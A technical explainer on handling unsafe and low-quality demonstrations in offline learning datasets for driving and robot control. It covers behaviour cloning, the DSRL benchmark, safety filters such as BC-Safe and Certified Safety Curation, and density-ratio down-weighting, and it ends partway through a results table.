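# Handling Unsafe and Low-Quality Demonstrations in Offline Learning Datasets

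## What an offline learner does with bad examples

Offline learning trains a decision-making system on a fixed record of past behaviour. The system does not act in the world while it learns, so a half-trained controller does not have to drive on a public road to improve. But the system can learn only from the record, and most records of real behaviour contain episodes that nobody wants repeated.

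*SafeMIL*, by Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, describes a typical case in which a large dataset of human driving includes drivers who run red lights or come too close to other vehicles, and those trips are not labelled. Each trip is a trajectory, the recorded sequence of states and actions in one episode. A state is what the car's sensors register at one moment (position, speed, the colour of the light ahead), and an action is what the driver did at that moment. A trajectory used for learning is called a demonstration. Training on demonstrations produces a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each state.

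The simplest way to get a policy out of such a log is behaviour cloning, which treats driving as a prediction problem: given the recorded state, predict the recorded action. Training adjusts the policy π to make this loss as small as possible, with the sum running over every state s and action a in the dataset:

L(π) = − Σ log π(a | s)

A recorded action adds nothing to the loss if the policy gives it probability 1, and about 3 if the policy gives it probability 0.05. The formula treats every recorded action this way, regardless of the trip's purpose or dangers.

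Offline reinforcement learning works from the same kind of fixed dataset but adds a reward, a number at each step that measures how well the task is going, and searches for the policy that collects the most reward in total. Where safety matters, researchers add a cost, a number charged for each safety violation, and a budget, the largest total cost they will allow in an episode. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting constrained problem with R(τ) and C(τ) for the total reward and total cost of a trajectory τ, and κ for the budget:

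maximise E[R(τ)] over policies π, subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

E is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. The constraint limits only this average, so a policy can satisfy it even when some of its episodes exceed the budget.

### Three kinds of bad data

An unsafe trajectory has a total cost above the budget or contains behaviour that people judge harmful. A low-quality trajectory does the task badly without necessarily causing harm. An off-distribution trajectory contains states or actions that the intended policy would not produce, whether or not anything is wrong with them.

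Three trips from the log illustrate the difference between low-quality, unsafe and off-distribution examples. The first driver crosses town at half the speed limit, stops at every light and arrives twenty minutes late. This trip is low-quality but entirely safe. The second driver runs two red lights and arrives early. This trip is unsafe, but if the reward measures progress, it scores among the best in the log. The third driver hits ice, steers into the slide, eases off the accelerator and carries on. This trip is off-distribution because careful drivers seldom get into that state, but every action in it is correct.

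The categories overlap. The intended policy would neither crawl nor run red lights, so strictly speaking the slow trip and the fast one are also off-distribution, while the skid is only off-distribution. The distinction still matters in practice because filters affect each category differently. A filter that keeps the trips with the highest reward would discard the slow trip and keep the one where the driver ran red lights. A filter that keeps the trips most like ordinary careful driving might discard the skid, which could be the log's only example of how to recover from one.

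Unsafe behaviour earns high rewards often enough that Burnwal and colleagues define a "non-preferred" trajectory as one that has a high return and violates the constraints. Liu and colleagues plotted total reward against total cost for simulated tasks and found that the highest achievable reward generally rose with cost, most clearly in tasks with little randomness. The pattern was weaker in tasks with random starting positions, because an agent sometimes began with a clear path to its goal and reached it without a violation. A low total cost can therefore result from an easy episode as well as from a careful policy.

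### Why a clone copies the mixture

Suppose that 1,000 trajectories reach the same junction on red, and that in 50 of them the driver goes through. The part of the loss that concerns this state is

− 950 log π(stop) − 50 log π(go)

With the two probabilities constrained to sum to 1, the loss is smallest at π(go) = 50/1,000, so the ideal clone runs the light 5% of the time. At every state, its action probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) derives this as part of a more general result covering weighted data. Collecting more trips in the same proportions doesn't lower the 5%, but only makes it more exact.

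Small violation rates compound over an episode. If a trip passes 20 such junctions and the clone's choices at them are independent, the probability that it stops at all of them is 0.95 to the power 20, or about 0.36, so about 64% of its trips contain at least one violation.

Whether the clone is then worse than the log depends on who the 50 drivers were. If a different, random 50 ran each light, about 64% of the logged trips already contained a violation, and the clone reproduces the log fairly well. If the same 50 ran all 20 lights, 95% of the logged trips were clean, compared with 36% of the clone's. The average is one violation per trip in either case, so a constraint on the average number of violations would not detect the difference. In the second case, the clone has lost the correlation between one junction and the next. A policy whose only input is the present state cannot reproduce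 a mix of drivers who always stop and drivers who never do, so it spreads the risk from a few drivers over every trip.

Haroon and Fleming prove the extreme version of this. They imagine a corridor of T steps, with one safe and one risky action at each step, where the state records only how far along the agent is. A fraction q of the trajectories comes from an expert who is always safe. The rest come from a policy that takes the safe action with probability p, independently at each step. The clone takes the safe action with probability q + (1 − q)p, so its chance of completing an episode without a risky action is that number to the power T, which tends to zero as the corridor lengthens. With the values in their simulation, q = 0.2 and p = 0.7, the per-step probability is 0.76. Over 20 steps, the clone avoids every risky action in about 0.4% of episodes, although a fifth of its training trajectories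 are entirely safe. Real states usually contain some information about earlier actions. For example, a car that has just run one light may be travelling faster. A real clone can therefore preserve part of the correlation between actions that is lost in the corridor.

The effect on performance has a similar form. Li, Xu and colleagues, in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, consider a dataset in which a fraction η of the trajectories comes from an expert and the remainder from some other policy. They show that a clone of the whole set falls short of the expert's expected return by at most the order of

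(1 − η)(V_expert − V_other) + |S| H² log N / N

where the V terms are the expected returns of the two policies, |S| is the number of states, H the length of an episode and N the number of trajectories. The second term shrinks as the dataset grows. The first does not, and they construct a decision problem in which a gap of that size is unavoidable: the expert's action earns 1, the other policy's earns 0, and the clone picks the wrong one with probability 1 − η. They do not conclude that imperfect data always hurts. If the other policy is nearly as good as the expert, the first term is small, and the larger dataset can leave the clone better off than a handful of expert trajectories would.

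All of this assumes the controller samples its actions from the probabilities it has learned. A controller that always takes the most probable action would stop at every light in the example, because the learned probability of stopping is 95%. At a junction where 60% of the recorded drivers went through, it would go through every time.

### Compounding error

A cloned policy would also make mistakes even if its training data were flawless. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how a small error moves a robot into a state that is unlikely under the expert's demonstrations. The policy has little relevant data there, so it makes further errors that build on one another, which researchers call compounding error.

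The clone's loss depends on how long an episode lasts. Let H be the number of steps in an episode and ε the probability that the clone picks the wrong action at any given state, with each step worth at most 1 in reward. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives Ross and Bagnell's classic bound, under which the clone loses at most on the order of H or εH², whichever is smaller. The square arises because the first mistake falls at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t − 1), and a learner that never recovers loses the reward from all H − t + 1 remaining steps. If ε is 0.001 and an episode lasts 100 steps, the clone loses 0.1 in total on average when each mistake affects only one step, but about 5 when it never recovers. The same paper proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can interact with the environment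 during training.

Many real tasks are easier than the worst case because the learner can recover from mistakes, as when a driver who drifts out of lane steers back. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the method of *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), takes advantage of this. The learner runs its current policy, an expert supplies the correct action for each state the policy reached, and these examples are added to the training set for the next round. In the original experiments, DAgger outperformed earlier approaches at steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros. An offline learner can't use this method because it can't run its policy or consult an expert. The closest substitute in a fixed log is a demonstration of someone else recovering from a mistake, so the skid example is more valuable than its rarity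 suggests.

Li and colleagues treat compounding error and contaminated data as separate problems. Adding more data in the same proportions reduces compounding error but leaves contamination unchanged. Each problem can still make the other worse. Once the cloned car has entered the junction on red, the log's only examples of what to do next may come from drivers who had just done the same. The contamination rate (the unsafe fraction of the training set) can therefore be 5% overall but close to 100% in the states that matter most.

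### The DSRL benchmark

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu and colleagues released as a common test for offline methods. It holds over 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks, with a reward and a cost recorded at every step. The last column below gives the cost they report for a clone trained on all the data, as a multiple of the budget.

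| Simulator | Tasks | Trajectories | What the agent does | Budgets | Cost of cloning everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 21 | 51,709 | Steers a simple robot to goals past hazards, or moves a simulated body under a speed limit | 20, 40, 80 | 3.03 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | 14,498 | Runs or circles as a ball, car, drone or four-legged "ant" | 10, 20, 40 | 3.36 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 9,000 | Drives in traffic, with costs for collisions, leaving the road and speeding | 10, 20, 40 | 2.06 |

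The demonstrators are programs. For most tasks, Liu and colleagues trained a range of safe reinforcement learning algorithms under rising and falling budgets, pooled the trajectories, and thinned out clusters with nearly the same total reward and cost. For the driving tasks, they varied the aggressiveness of a standard driver model. This spreads the data widely across good and bad outcomes, so the share of unsafe trajectories reflects the benchmark's design rather than how often people drive badly. In the fifteen tasks that Haroon and Fleming use, only 9 to 52% of the trajectories are safe, so unsafe ones are far more common than in a log with one bad trip in twenty.

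The experimenter chooses the budget, which the recorded behaviour does not determine. A trajectory with a total cost of 30 is unsafe under a budget of 20 but safe under a budget of 40. Liu and colleagues test each method at three budgets per task, divide the policy's cost by each budget, and call the policy safe if this normalised cost averages less than 1. Later work such as *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same budgets and rule. Under this rule, a policy can pass even if it exceeds one of the budgets. For example, a driving policy that incurs a cost of 16 in every episode exceeds the budget of 10, but its normalised costs under budgets of 10, 20 and 40 are 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.93. Haroon and Fleming instead use a single budget per task, 20 for the speed-limited tasks and 25 for navigation. They label each trajectory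 either fully safe or fully unsafe, so a cost of 26 against a budget of 25 makes it fully unsafe.

Under either scheme, a policy cloned from the whole dataset usually exceeds the cost budget. It stays within budget on 7 of the 38 tasks in Liu and colleagues' results and on 2 of 15 in Haroon and Fleming's. In the latter, its cost is 175 against a budget of 20 on the task where a simulated ant must keep to a speed limit. The mixture of trajectories also affects other learners. When Liu and colleagues deleted the high-reward trajectories from the low-cost half of the data, high reward remained available mainly at high cost, and the methods they tested on BulletSafetyGym generally learned policies with higher reward and higher cost.

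An offline learner can still act unsafely or too cautiously when every step in its data has a cost label. CPQ, an offline reinforcement learning method that penalises actions with a high estimated future cost, incurred about 12.5 times the cost budget on one of the car navigation tasks. Across the driving tasks, it used only 6% of the budget and collected almost no reward. Liu and colleagues attribute such swings to errors in the cost estimates, since a slight underestimate makes a risky action look permissible and a slight overestimate rules out useful actions.

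### Four responses

Removal deletes unsafe trajectories before training, so the policy never fits them. Down-weighting keeps them in the dataset but multiplies their part of the loss by a number below one. Other methods use them as undesirable demonstrations, which are examples of what not to do. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (Hoang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) proposes this approach for behaviour such as unsafe lane changes, which a policy should not imitate at any weight. Labelling keeps the unsafe data in training with a marker attached, so the policy learns to tie the bad behaviour to the marker and operators can leave the marker out when they run the policy.

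## The case for removing unsafe trajectories

Suppose someone deletes the 50 trips that ran the light, leaving the 950 that stopped. The loss at that junction becomes −950 log π(stop), and the loss-minimising probability of running the light falls from 5% to zero. The case for removal is therefore that a policy should not take an action that never appears in its training data.

Removing whole unsafe trajectories also preserves good behaviour that cloning the mixed dataset would disrupt. In Haroon and Fleming's corridor, a policy cloned from all the data almost always takes a risky action somewhere, while one cloned only from the zero-cost trajectories is safe at every step, however long the corridor. This fails only if the dataset contains no zero-cost trajectory. For N trajectories, the probability of that is at most (1 − q)^N, where q is the expert's share of them, or about 1 in 70,000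 when q = 0.2 and N = 50.

Removing unsafe trajectories also has practical advantages. Anyone can inspect a cleaned dataset before a policy exists, whereas measuring how often a policy breaks the rules requires running it, with all the risks that offline learning avoids. A dataset also needs to be cleaned only once for every learner that trains on it, while a penalty has to be built into each learner's loss separately.

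The argument is weaker for real policies than for the ideal clone. A neural network has to generalise to states it has not seen, and when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, it usually assigns some probability to actions that nobody chose. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) train a policy only on transitions that avoid unsafe states, but warn that it can still reach states outside that data when it runs. They therefore use it only to constrain what a second policy learns. Experiments are needed to determine how much removing unsafe trajectories improves safety in practice.

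### Ranking episodes by reward

The best-known filter, percentile cloning, ranks episodes by return (total reward) rather than safety and clones only a top percentage of them. *Decision Transformer* (2021), which introduced a sequence model for offline reinforcement learning, used the top 10, 25, 40 and 100% of the data to check whether the new model was merely imitating the best episodes. It also warns that finding the best percentage requires running the resulting policies, so percentile cloning is not a realistic offline method. When the reward only marks success or failure, *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) avoids choosing a percentage by keeping only the successful trajectories.

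Discarding episodes has drawbacks even when task performance is the only concern. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) points out that a learner that keeps the top fraction ρ of N trajectories learns from only ρN of them. The discarded trajectories may still hold useful information about how the environment works. For example, a recording of someone driving at half the speed limit can still show how to brake.

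*Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) tested filtering on a real robot. Cloning all the trajectories scored 0.92 for reaching, 0.68 for sliding and 0.82 for lifting, while cloning only the top 90% scored 0.90, 0.66 and 0.78. On pick-and-place, the hardest task, cloning the full set scored 0.82 and cloning the top half scored 0.72. These differences are smaller than the spread of the scores, so they are only weak evidence that filtering did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Most of the data was already good, which left little for a filter to improve.

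Return ranking fails as a safety filter because unsafe behavior can raise the return, as when a driver arrives early by running two red lights. In each of fifteen tasks, Haroon and Fleming kept as many of the highest-return trajectories as the dataset had safe ones, and the clone trained on them exceeded the cost budget every time. A clone trained on a random selection of the same size exceeded it on fourteen tasks. When they kept the lowest-return trajectories instead, the clone stayed within budget on eight tasks but went far over on four of the five speed-limited ones, although the trajectories it learned from had low costs.

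### Keeping the episodes within budget

BC-Safe, a baseline from the DSRL benchmark, clones only the trajectories whose total cost is at or below the budget κ. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that BC-Safe meets the benchmark's safety rule on 31 of 38 tasks, compared with 7 for cloning every trajectory.

The table gives their average reward and cost for each simulator. Cost is a multiple of the budget, and reward runs from roughly 0 for the worst return in the dataset to 1 for the best.

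| Simulator | Clone of everything (reward / cost) | BC-Safe (reward / cost) | Boundary-to-Region (reward / cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.42 / 0.73 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.62 / 0.50 |
| MetaDrive | 0.42 / 2.06 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.72 / 0.62 |

BC-Safe cuts the average cost to between a quarter and a third of that of cloning the full dataset, but it also earns less reward, losing more than half in the driving simulator. Boundary-to-Region starts with the same filter but uses the remaining trips differently, and it recovers the lost reward. Deleting the unsafe trips therefore cannot be the whole reason for BC-Safe's poor driving scores.

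Boundary-to-Region trains a sequence model on recent states and actions, the return still to collect, and the cost it may still incur. At run time, the operator sets the initial cost allowance to the budget, say 20. Few recorded episodes cost exactly 20, so the model would have few examples that start with that allowance. Su and colleagues therefore add the unused part of the budget, κ − C(τ), to the allowance at every step of each safe episode. For an episode that cost 5 in total, the allowance then falls from 20 to 15 instead of from 5 to 0. The states and actions do not change. The model can now learn from every safe episode how to act when the allowance starts at 20, and it stays within budget on 35 of the 38 tasks.

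When Su and colleagues left out the filter and kept the rest of the method, costs rose markedly and varied more between training runs, while reward sometimes improved slightly. This is weaker evidence for removing unsafe episodes than it looks, because without the filter the shift also applies to those episodes. An episode with a cost of 60, for example, starts with an allowance of 20, as though it had met the budget. The experiment therefore shows that the shift needs the filter, but it does not test whether the model could have learned from the unsafe episodes with their true costs attached.

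A filter also leaves less data, and Su and colleagues tested how this affected their method. They retrained it on 5, 20, 50 and 100% of the safe trajectories in four tasks, with a cost budget of 10. In two BulletSafetyGym tasks, the policies still met the budget with 20% of the safe trajectories, but with 5% their costs were about 2.4 and 2.5 times the budget. In one driving task, the policy met the budget with 5%, had a cost of 2.6 times the budget with 20%, and met the budget again with 50%. Each setting had only three training runs, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much safe data is enough.

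### How Certified Safety Curation works

BC-Safe and Boundary-to-Region both require information on whether each trajectory met the budget. The driving log doesn't include this information, and writing a formula to compute it from sensor data may be harder than recognising a dangerous trip on sight. Haroon and Fleming designed Certified Safety Curation for people who can say which of two short clips looks safer and can occasionally judge whether a whole episode went over budget.

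It begins with a neural network that assigns a safety value V(s) to each state. The network never sees actions. Its training data consists of 1,000 pairs of clips, each with a note of which clip is safer, and it fits the standard Bradley–Terry model of such comparisons:

Pr(clip A is safer than clip B) = 1 / (1 + exp(V_B − V_A))

V_A and V_B are the sums of V(s) over the states in clips A and B. If V_A exceeds V_B by 2, the model gives an 88% chance that A is safer.

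Each trajectory then gets a score, the mean of V(s) over all its states:

g(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ V(s)

The mean matters because the comparisons constrain only the totals. Many different sets of state values would fit the same judgements equally well, and the clips directly cover only about 1 to 4% of the states in each dataset. The value of any one state is therefore unreliable, but much of the error cancels over hundreds of states. On held-out clips, the network ranked the safer one first 80 to 100% of the time, depending on the task. Haroon and Fleming also found that scoring whole episodes worked better than weighting single steps.

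The next stage chooses how many of the highest-scoring trajectories to keep. Someone draws 200 trajectories at random from the full dataset and labels each by whether it exceeded the budget. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold, which keeps the top 15% of scores, and counts the unsafe trajectories among the labelled ones in that selection. It then calculates the probability of seeing so few if more than a fraction α of the selection were unsafe. If that probability is at most δ, the threshold passes and the procedure tries the next, looser one, down to a threshold that keeps 70% of the data. It stops at the first failure and returns the last threshold that passed.

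In the main experiments, α is 0.25 and δ is 0.1. About 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories fall in the top 15%. If a quarter of that selection were unsafe, the chance of finding 4 or fewer unsafe trajectories among the 30 would be just under 10%, and the chance of finding 5 or fewer would be about 20%. The strictest threshold therefore passes with 4 unsafe trajectories and fails with 5, so the selection is certified only if the unsafe share of its labelled trajectories is about half the limit or less.

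If even the strictest threshold fails, the procedure returns a selection marked as uncertified. The size of this selection comes from a cautious estimate of the safe share of the dataset, based on the same 200 labels. Whether or not the selection is certified, the last step is ordinary behaviour cloning on the selected trajectories.

### What the certificate guarantees

Writing S for the selection and unsafe(S) for the fraction of it that exceeds the budget, the guarantee is

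Pr[a threshold passes and unsafe(S) > α] ≤ δ

The procedure has at most a 10% chance, over the random draw of the 200 trajectories, of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe. The proof requires only that the scores and the list of thresholds are fixed before the draw. Inaccurate scores lead to more refusals but do not raise this limit on false certificates. Haroon and Fleming repeated the draw 2,000 times for each of fourteen tasks, with several sample sizes and versions of the score, and the highest rate of false certificates they found was 7.8%.

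The formula limits how often a certificate is both issued and wrong, but it does not guarantee that an issued certificate has a 90% chance of being right. In the task where a wheeled robot called Point steers to a goal, the procedure certified a selection in 65% of draws, and about 7% of those certificates were false. In the speed-limited ant task, it issued 25 certificates in 6,000 draws, and all were false. Dividing δ by the probability of certification gives a limit on the error rate among issued certificates, which is about 15% for the Point task and too high to be useful for the ant task. A certificate is strong evidence only where the procedure issues certificates often, and Haroon and Fleming show how to estimate that frequency from the same 200 labels.

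More labels help only some datasets. If more than a quarter of the best-scoring 15% of trajectories are unsafe, the chance of certification stays at or below 10% no matter how many labels people collect. In the Point task, the best-scoring trajectories are safe enough that 360 labels would raise the chance of certification from about 65% to 90%.

### Results on fifteen tasks

Haroon and Fleming compared the method with others on five speed-limited tasks and ten navigation tasks from DSRL. The table shows the number of tasks on which each policy's average cost stayed within budget. CDT, CPQ and COptiDICE are offline reinforcement learning methods that train on the whole dataset, using a cost for every step.

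| Method | Safety information it uses | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of everything | None | 2 of 15 |
| Clone of the highest-return selection | None | 0 of 15 |
| BC-Safe | A yes-or-no label on every trajectory | 12 of 15 |
| Certified Safety Curation | 1,000 clip comparisons and 200 yes-or-no labels | 12 of 15 |
| Filter trained on the 200 labels alone | 200 yes-or-no labels | 11 of 15 |
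| CDT | A cost at every step | 5 of 15 |
| CPQ | A cost at every step | 4 of 15 |
| COptiDICE | A cost at every step | 2 of 15 |

The two best filters beat the methods that use far more information, and this does not seem to be specific to one laboratory's implementation. Su and colleagues, who take some of their results from the original benchmark, report that BC-Safe stays within budget on 13 of the same fifteen tasks and CDT on 6, under budgets that are looser on average.

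At α = 0.25, the procedure certified selections on only four tasks, two speed-limited (HalfCheetah and Walker2d) and two navigation (CarGoal1 and PointGoal1). The other eight of the twelve safe policies came from selections it did not certify. Haroon and Fleming attribute this gap to their all-or-nothing label, under which trajectories barely over budget can make a selection fail the test even though the policy cloned from it is safe. Loosening α to 0.40 produced certificates on eight of the nine tasks they examined most closely.

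The clip comparisons also add little to the task count, since a classifier trained only on the 200 labels came within one task of the full method. But because the comparisons supply the training signal, all 200 labels can be used to audit the selection.

A policy that stays within budget on average can still exceed it in many episodes. Across the fifteen tasks, Haroon and Fleming report a 22% chance that an episode exceeds its budget with their method, compared with 24% for BC-Safe and 63% for cloning all trajectories.

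Filtering for safety greatly reduced reward on several tasks. On PointGoal1 the filtered clone earned 7.2, against 17.5 for a clone of everything, and on PointButton1 it earned about zero, against 7.5. To recover some of the reward, an operator can use percentile cloning, training only on the higher-return half of the selected trajectories. This kept all four certified tasks within budget. On the speed-limited Hopper task, which had failed certification, it raised the average cost to 82 against a budget of 20, because the selection still contained too many unsafe trajectories with high returns.

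### Retraining other learners on the cleaned data

Haroon and Fleming tested whether learners later trained on certified data also benefit. For each of the four tasks, they took three certified selections and retrained CDT three times on each. All 36 runs stayed within budget, including 9 on selections that were actually slightly or moderately over the 25% limit.

Half of those runs were on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where CDT had already been safe with the full dataset, so the main evidence comes from the other 18. On CarGoal1 and PointGoal1, CDT trained on the full dataset had a cost of about 37 against a budget of 25. Retraining it on the selection the procedure would normally use reduced the cost to 6.8 and 5.4, respectively. Lowering CDT's input cost target to a fifth of the budget had not brought it within budget on either task. Retraining also reduced its reward, from 26.1 to 7.5 on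 CarGoal1 and from 20.2 to 5.2 on PointGoal1, because much of the earlier reward came from behaviour that the filter removed.

The benefit depends on how clean the data is and which method learns from it. At α = 0.40, plain clones stayed within budget on 22 of 24 certified selections, but CDT did so on only 14. On PointGoal1, CDT incurred a higher cost with the loosely filtered data than with no filtering (41.5 against 36.8). Haroon and Fleming attribute this to how each method learns. A clone averages over its data, so a safe majority outweighs an unsafe minority. CDT aims for a high return at run time, so it can imitate the unsafe minority that earned one.

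Some violations do not come from the data. On CarRun, a BulletSafetyGym task with a cost budget of 10, a policy cloned from the unfiltered dataset had a cost of only 0.7, but CDT's was 11.8. One of three CDT runs still exceeded the budget after filtering left a selection in which only 5% of trajectories were unsafe.

### Objections and replies

A clean dataset does not guarantee a safe policy, as the Swimmer task shows. The selection there was 14.5% unsafe, within the 25% limit, yet the policy cloned from it had a cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Even BC-Safe, which was trained only on safe trajectories, had a cost of 37. A larger selection made with the same scores brought the cost down to 15, so the strict filter had probably removed data that the clone needed to control the robot. Haroon and Fleming acknowledge this limitation and report the policy's cost separately from the certificate.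 They argue that a certificate for the policy would be a stronger statement but would require running the policy, whereas the data can be certified before any policy is trained.

Some datasets contain no safe subset worth cloning. On PointButton2 and PointCircle2, BC-Safe had costs of 33 and 44 against a budget of 25, even though every trajectory was correctly labeled. Haroon and Fleming argue that refusal is the right response in both cases, and their procedure did refuse on every run. This is reasonable for PointButton2, where no method in their study met the budget. For PointCircle2, their appendix suggests otherwise, because CDT, trained on all the data with a cost target of 5, had a cost of 10. With the same target on Swimmer, it had a cost of 7 and earned more reward than the filtered clone. So on two of the three tasks where filtering failed, the full dataset contained enough information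 to learn a safe policy. CDT is not a general replacement for removal, however, since it failed on all eight of the Goal and Button navigation tasks.

Removal can also produce a policy that is safe because it does almost nothing. On DroneRun, a simulated drone task with a cost budget of 10, the policy cloned from all the data earned a reward of 383 at a cost of 37. BC-Safe brought the cost to zero but earned 160, and Certified Safety Curation earned 42. CDT trained on the full data earned 402 at a cost of 3. Haroon and Fleming acknowledge that their procedure does not detect this kind of collapse, and they expect that detecting it would require measuring the policy itself.

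Another doubt is that no person supplied the labels. The benchmark's own cost function was used to determine which clip in each pair was safer and whether each of the 200 trajectories exceeded its budget. Haroon and Fleming tested the effect of mistakes by adding noise to the labels and by simulating a labeller who errs more often when two clips are close. The filter became less precise but issued no false certificates in those tests. These simulated errors are random, whereas people tend to repeat the same mistakes. If every reviewer overlooks tailgating, trips with tailgating will count as safe both in the labels used to train the network and in the 200 used to check the result, so the certificate will cover them too.

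## The case for down-weighting by resemblance to good data

A filter has to keep or delete every trajectory, even when the evidence about it is nearly balanced. With down-weighting, the learner can still train on a trajectory that seems 60% likely to be safe, but at a reduced weight.

This matters most when clean data is scarce. A company might have 50 trips by vetted drivers and a million by everyone else. A policy cloned from the 50 would learn only good habits, but its small errors would soon take it into states that those trips never reached. Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, note that demonstrations from novices, mediocre experts and half-trained simulated agents are cheap and cover many more states. On four simulated running tasks, Li and colleagues found that a policy cloned from a single expert trajectory closed 38% of the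 gap between a random policy and the expert. Adding a million unweighted steps from the expert's training history raised this to 92%.

### Deriving the weight

Let x be an example, either a whole trajectory or a single step. Write p_clean(x) for its probability under the good data and p_mix(x) for its probability under the mixed data. The ideal weight is the density ratio, p_clean(x) / p_mix(x). Averaging any loss ℓ over the mixed data with this weight gives

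Σ p_mix(x) · [p_clean(x) / p_mix(x)] · ℓ(x) = Σ p_clean(x) · ℓ(x)

The right-hand side is the average loss over good data, so the learner can train on the large log as though good drivers had recorded all of it. This works only if every kind of good example has some chance of appearing in the log.

Nobody can compute these probabilities directly for a long trajectory. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, estimate the ratio with a classifier instead. Its output d(x) lies between 0 and 1, and training pushes it towards 1 on a small clean set and towards 0 on the mixed set, using equal numbers of each:

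minimise − E_clean[log d(x)] − E_mix[log(1 − d(x))]

For any particular x, the relevant part of this loss is −p_clean log d − p_mix log(1 − d). Setting its derivative to zero gives p_clean / d = p_mix / (1 − d), and therefore

d / (1 − d) = p_clean / p_mix

An output of 0.5 corresponds to a weight of 1, which means the example is equally common in both sets. This requires equal numbers of clean and mixed examples. With ten mixed examples for every clean one, d/(1 − d) would be ten times too small and would need to be multiplied by ten.

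The last step puts the ratio into the cloning loss. Pandian and Baheri give each trajectory i one weight w_i, fix it, and train the policy to minimise

L(π) = − (1/N) Σ_i w_i Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t)

### A worked example with clipping

In the log of 1,000 trips, 50 drivers ran the light. If every driver in the clean set stopped and the classifier's only input is what happened at the junction, stopping has a probability of 1 in the clean set and 0.95 in the log. Each safe trip then has a weight of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and each unsafe trip has a weight of zero, so the clone never runs the light.

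Pandian and Baheri clip their weights to between 0.001 and 2. The 50 unsafe trips then have a total weight of 0.05 against 1,000 for the safe ones, and the ideal clone runs the light about 0.005% of the time. An imperfect classifier has a much larger effect here. If it outputs 0.1 for the unsafe trips instead of 0, each has a weight of 0.11, and the clone runs the light 0.55% of the time.

The upper limit matters when bad trips outnumber good ones. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 drivers ran the light, and the classifier outputs 0.2 for their trips, which gives each trip a weight of 0.25, for a total of 200. The ideal weight for a safe trip is now 1/0.2, or 5. Without a limit, the 200 safe trips have a total weight of 1,000, and the clone runs the light 17% of the time. With a limit of 2, their total weight falls to 400, and the clone runs the light 33% of the time.

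If r is the contamination rate, no trajectory's ideal weight exceeds 1/(1 − r), so an upper limit of 2 causes no error up to 50% contamination. Pandian and Baheri prove an error bound that does not contain r, provided the upper limit C is at least 1/(1 − r) and the lower limit is small enough. But the part of the bound due to limited data grows in proportion to C, and the part due to classifier error grows with (1 + C)². At 90% contamination, C must be at least 10, so (1 + C)² is at least 121, compared with 9 for a limit of 2. Heavily contaminated data therefore still requires a much better classifier.

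### Weighting single steps

Li and colleagues apply the same formula to individual state–action pairs. Their importance-weighted cloning trains the classifier to separate the expert's steps from the pooled steps of the expert and everyone else. They compare its theoretical guarantee with those of two simpler methods. A clone of the expert data alone falls short of the expert by at most the order of |S|H²/N_E, where N_E is the number of expert trajectories, and this shrinks as N_E grows. A clone of the pooled data keeps the permanent gap described earlier, so it can do worse than one that ignores the extra data. For importance-weighted cloning, the shortfall is at most the order of

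|S| H² / (N_E + N_S / μ)

where N_S is the number of extra trajectories and μ is the largest factor by which the expert takes any of its own state–action pairs more often than the other policy does. With 10 expert trajectories, 1,000 extra ones and μ = 20, the bound is the same as for 60 expert trajectories.

The guarantee depends on a classifier that can generalise. Li and colleagues prove that a classifier with a separate entry for each state–action pair, like a lookup table, gives zero weight to any good step missing from the expert data. The weighted clone is then identical to a clone of the expert data alone, so all the benefit comes from recognising good behaviour that the classifier has not seen before. The guarantee assumes features that make this possible. Li and colleagues offer no method for finding them, although neural networks usually learned adequate ones in their experiments.

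A classifier trained to output 0 on everything outside the expert set may learn to reject the good examples in the mixed data. An earlier method, DWBC, from *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2022), addresses this by treating the mixed data as unlabelled instead of bad and correcting the classifier's loss for an assumed share of good examples. It also trains the classifier and the policy together, and gives the classifier the policy's current log-probability for each action as an extra input.

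DWBC weights each mixed example by 1/(1 − d), where d is the classifier's output clipped to between 0.1 and 0.9, so the weights run from about 1.1 to 10. If half of the mixed examples were unsafe and the classifier separated them perfectly, the unsafe half would still have 10% of the total weight. A separate term for the expert set keeps the mixed data from outweighing a few clean trajectories. In one test on a simulated walking robot, the clean set held seven expert trajectories, and three more were mixed in with 1,000 random ones. DWBC scored 4,666, while behavioral cloning scored 3,078 when trained on the seven alone and 211 when trained on all the data.

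Li and colleagues tested both methods with two kinds of extra data. One came from the expert agent's training history. The other contained expert trajectories, some with corrupted actions. In the running tasks, five of the fifteen trajectories had random actions. Scores for the running tasks and Atari games are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100. The last column shows accuracy on an image classification task, with one style of picture as expert data and five other styles as extra data.

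| Method | Running, training history | Running, noisy expert | Atari, training history | Atari, noisy expert | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of expert data alone | 38 | 38 | 32 | 32 | 84.1 |
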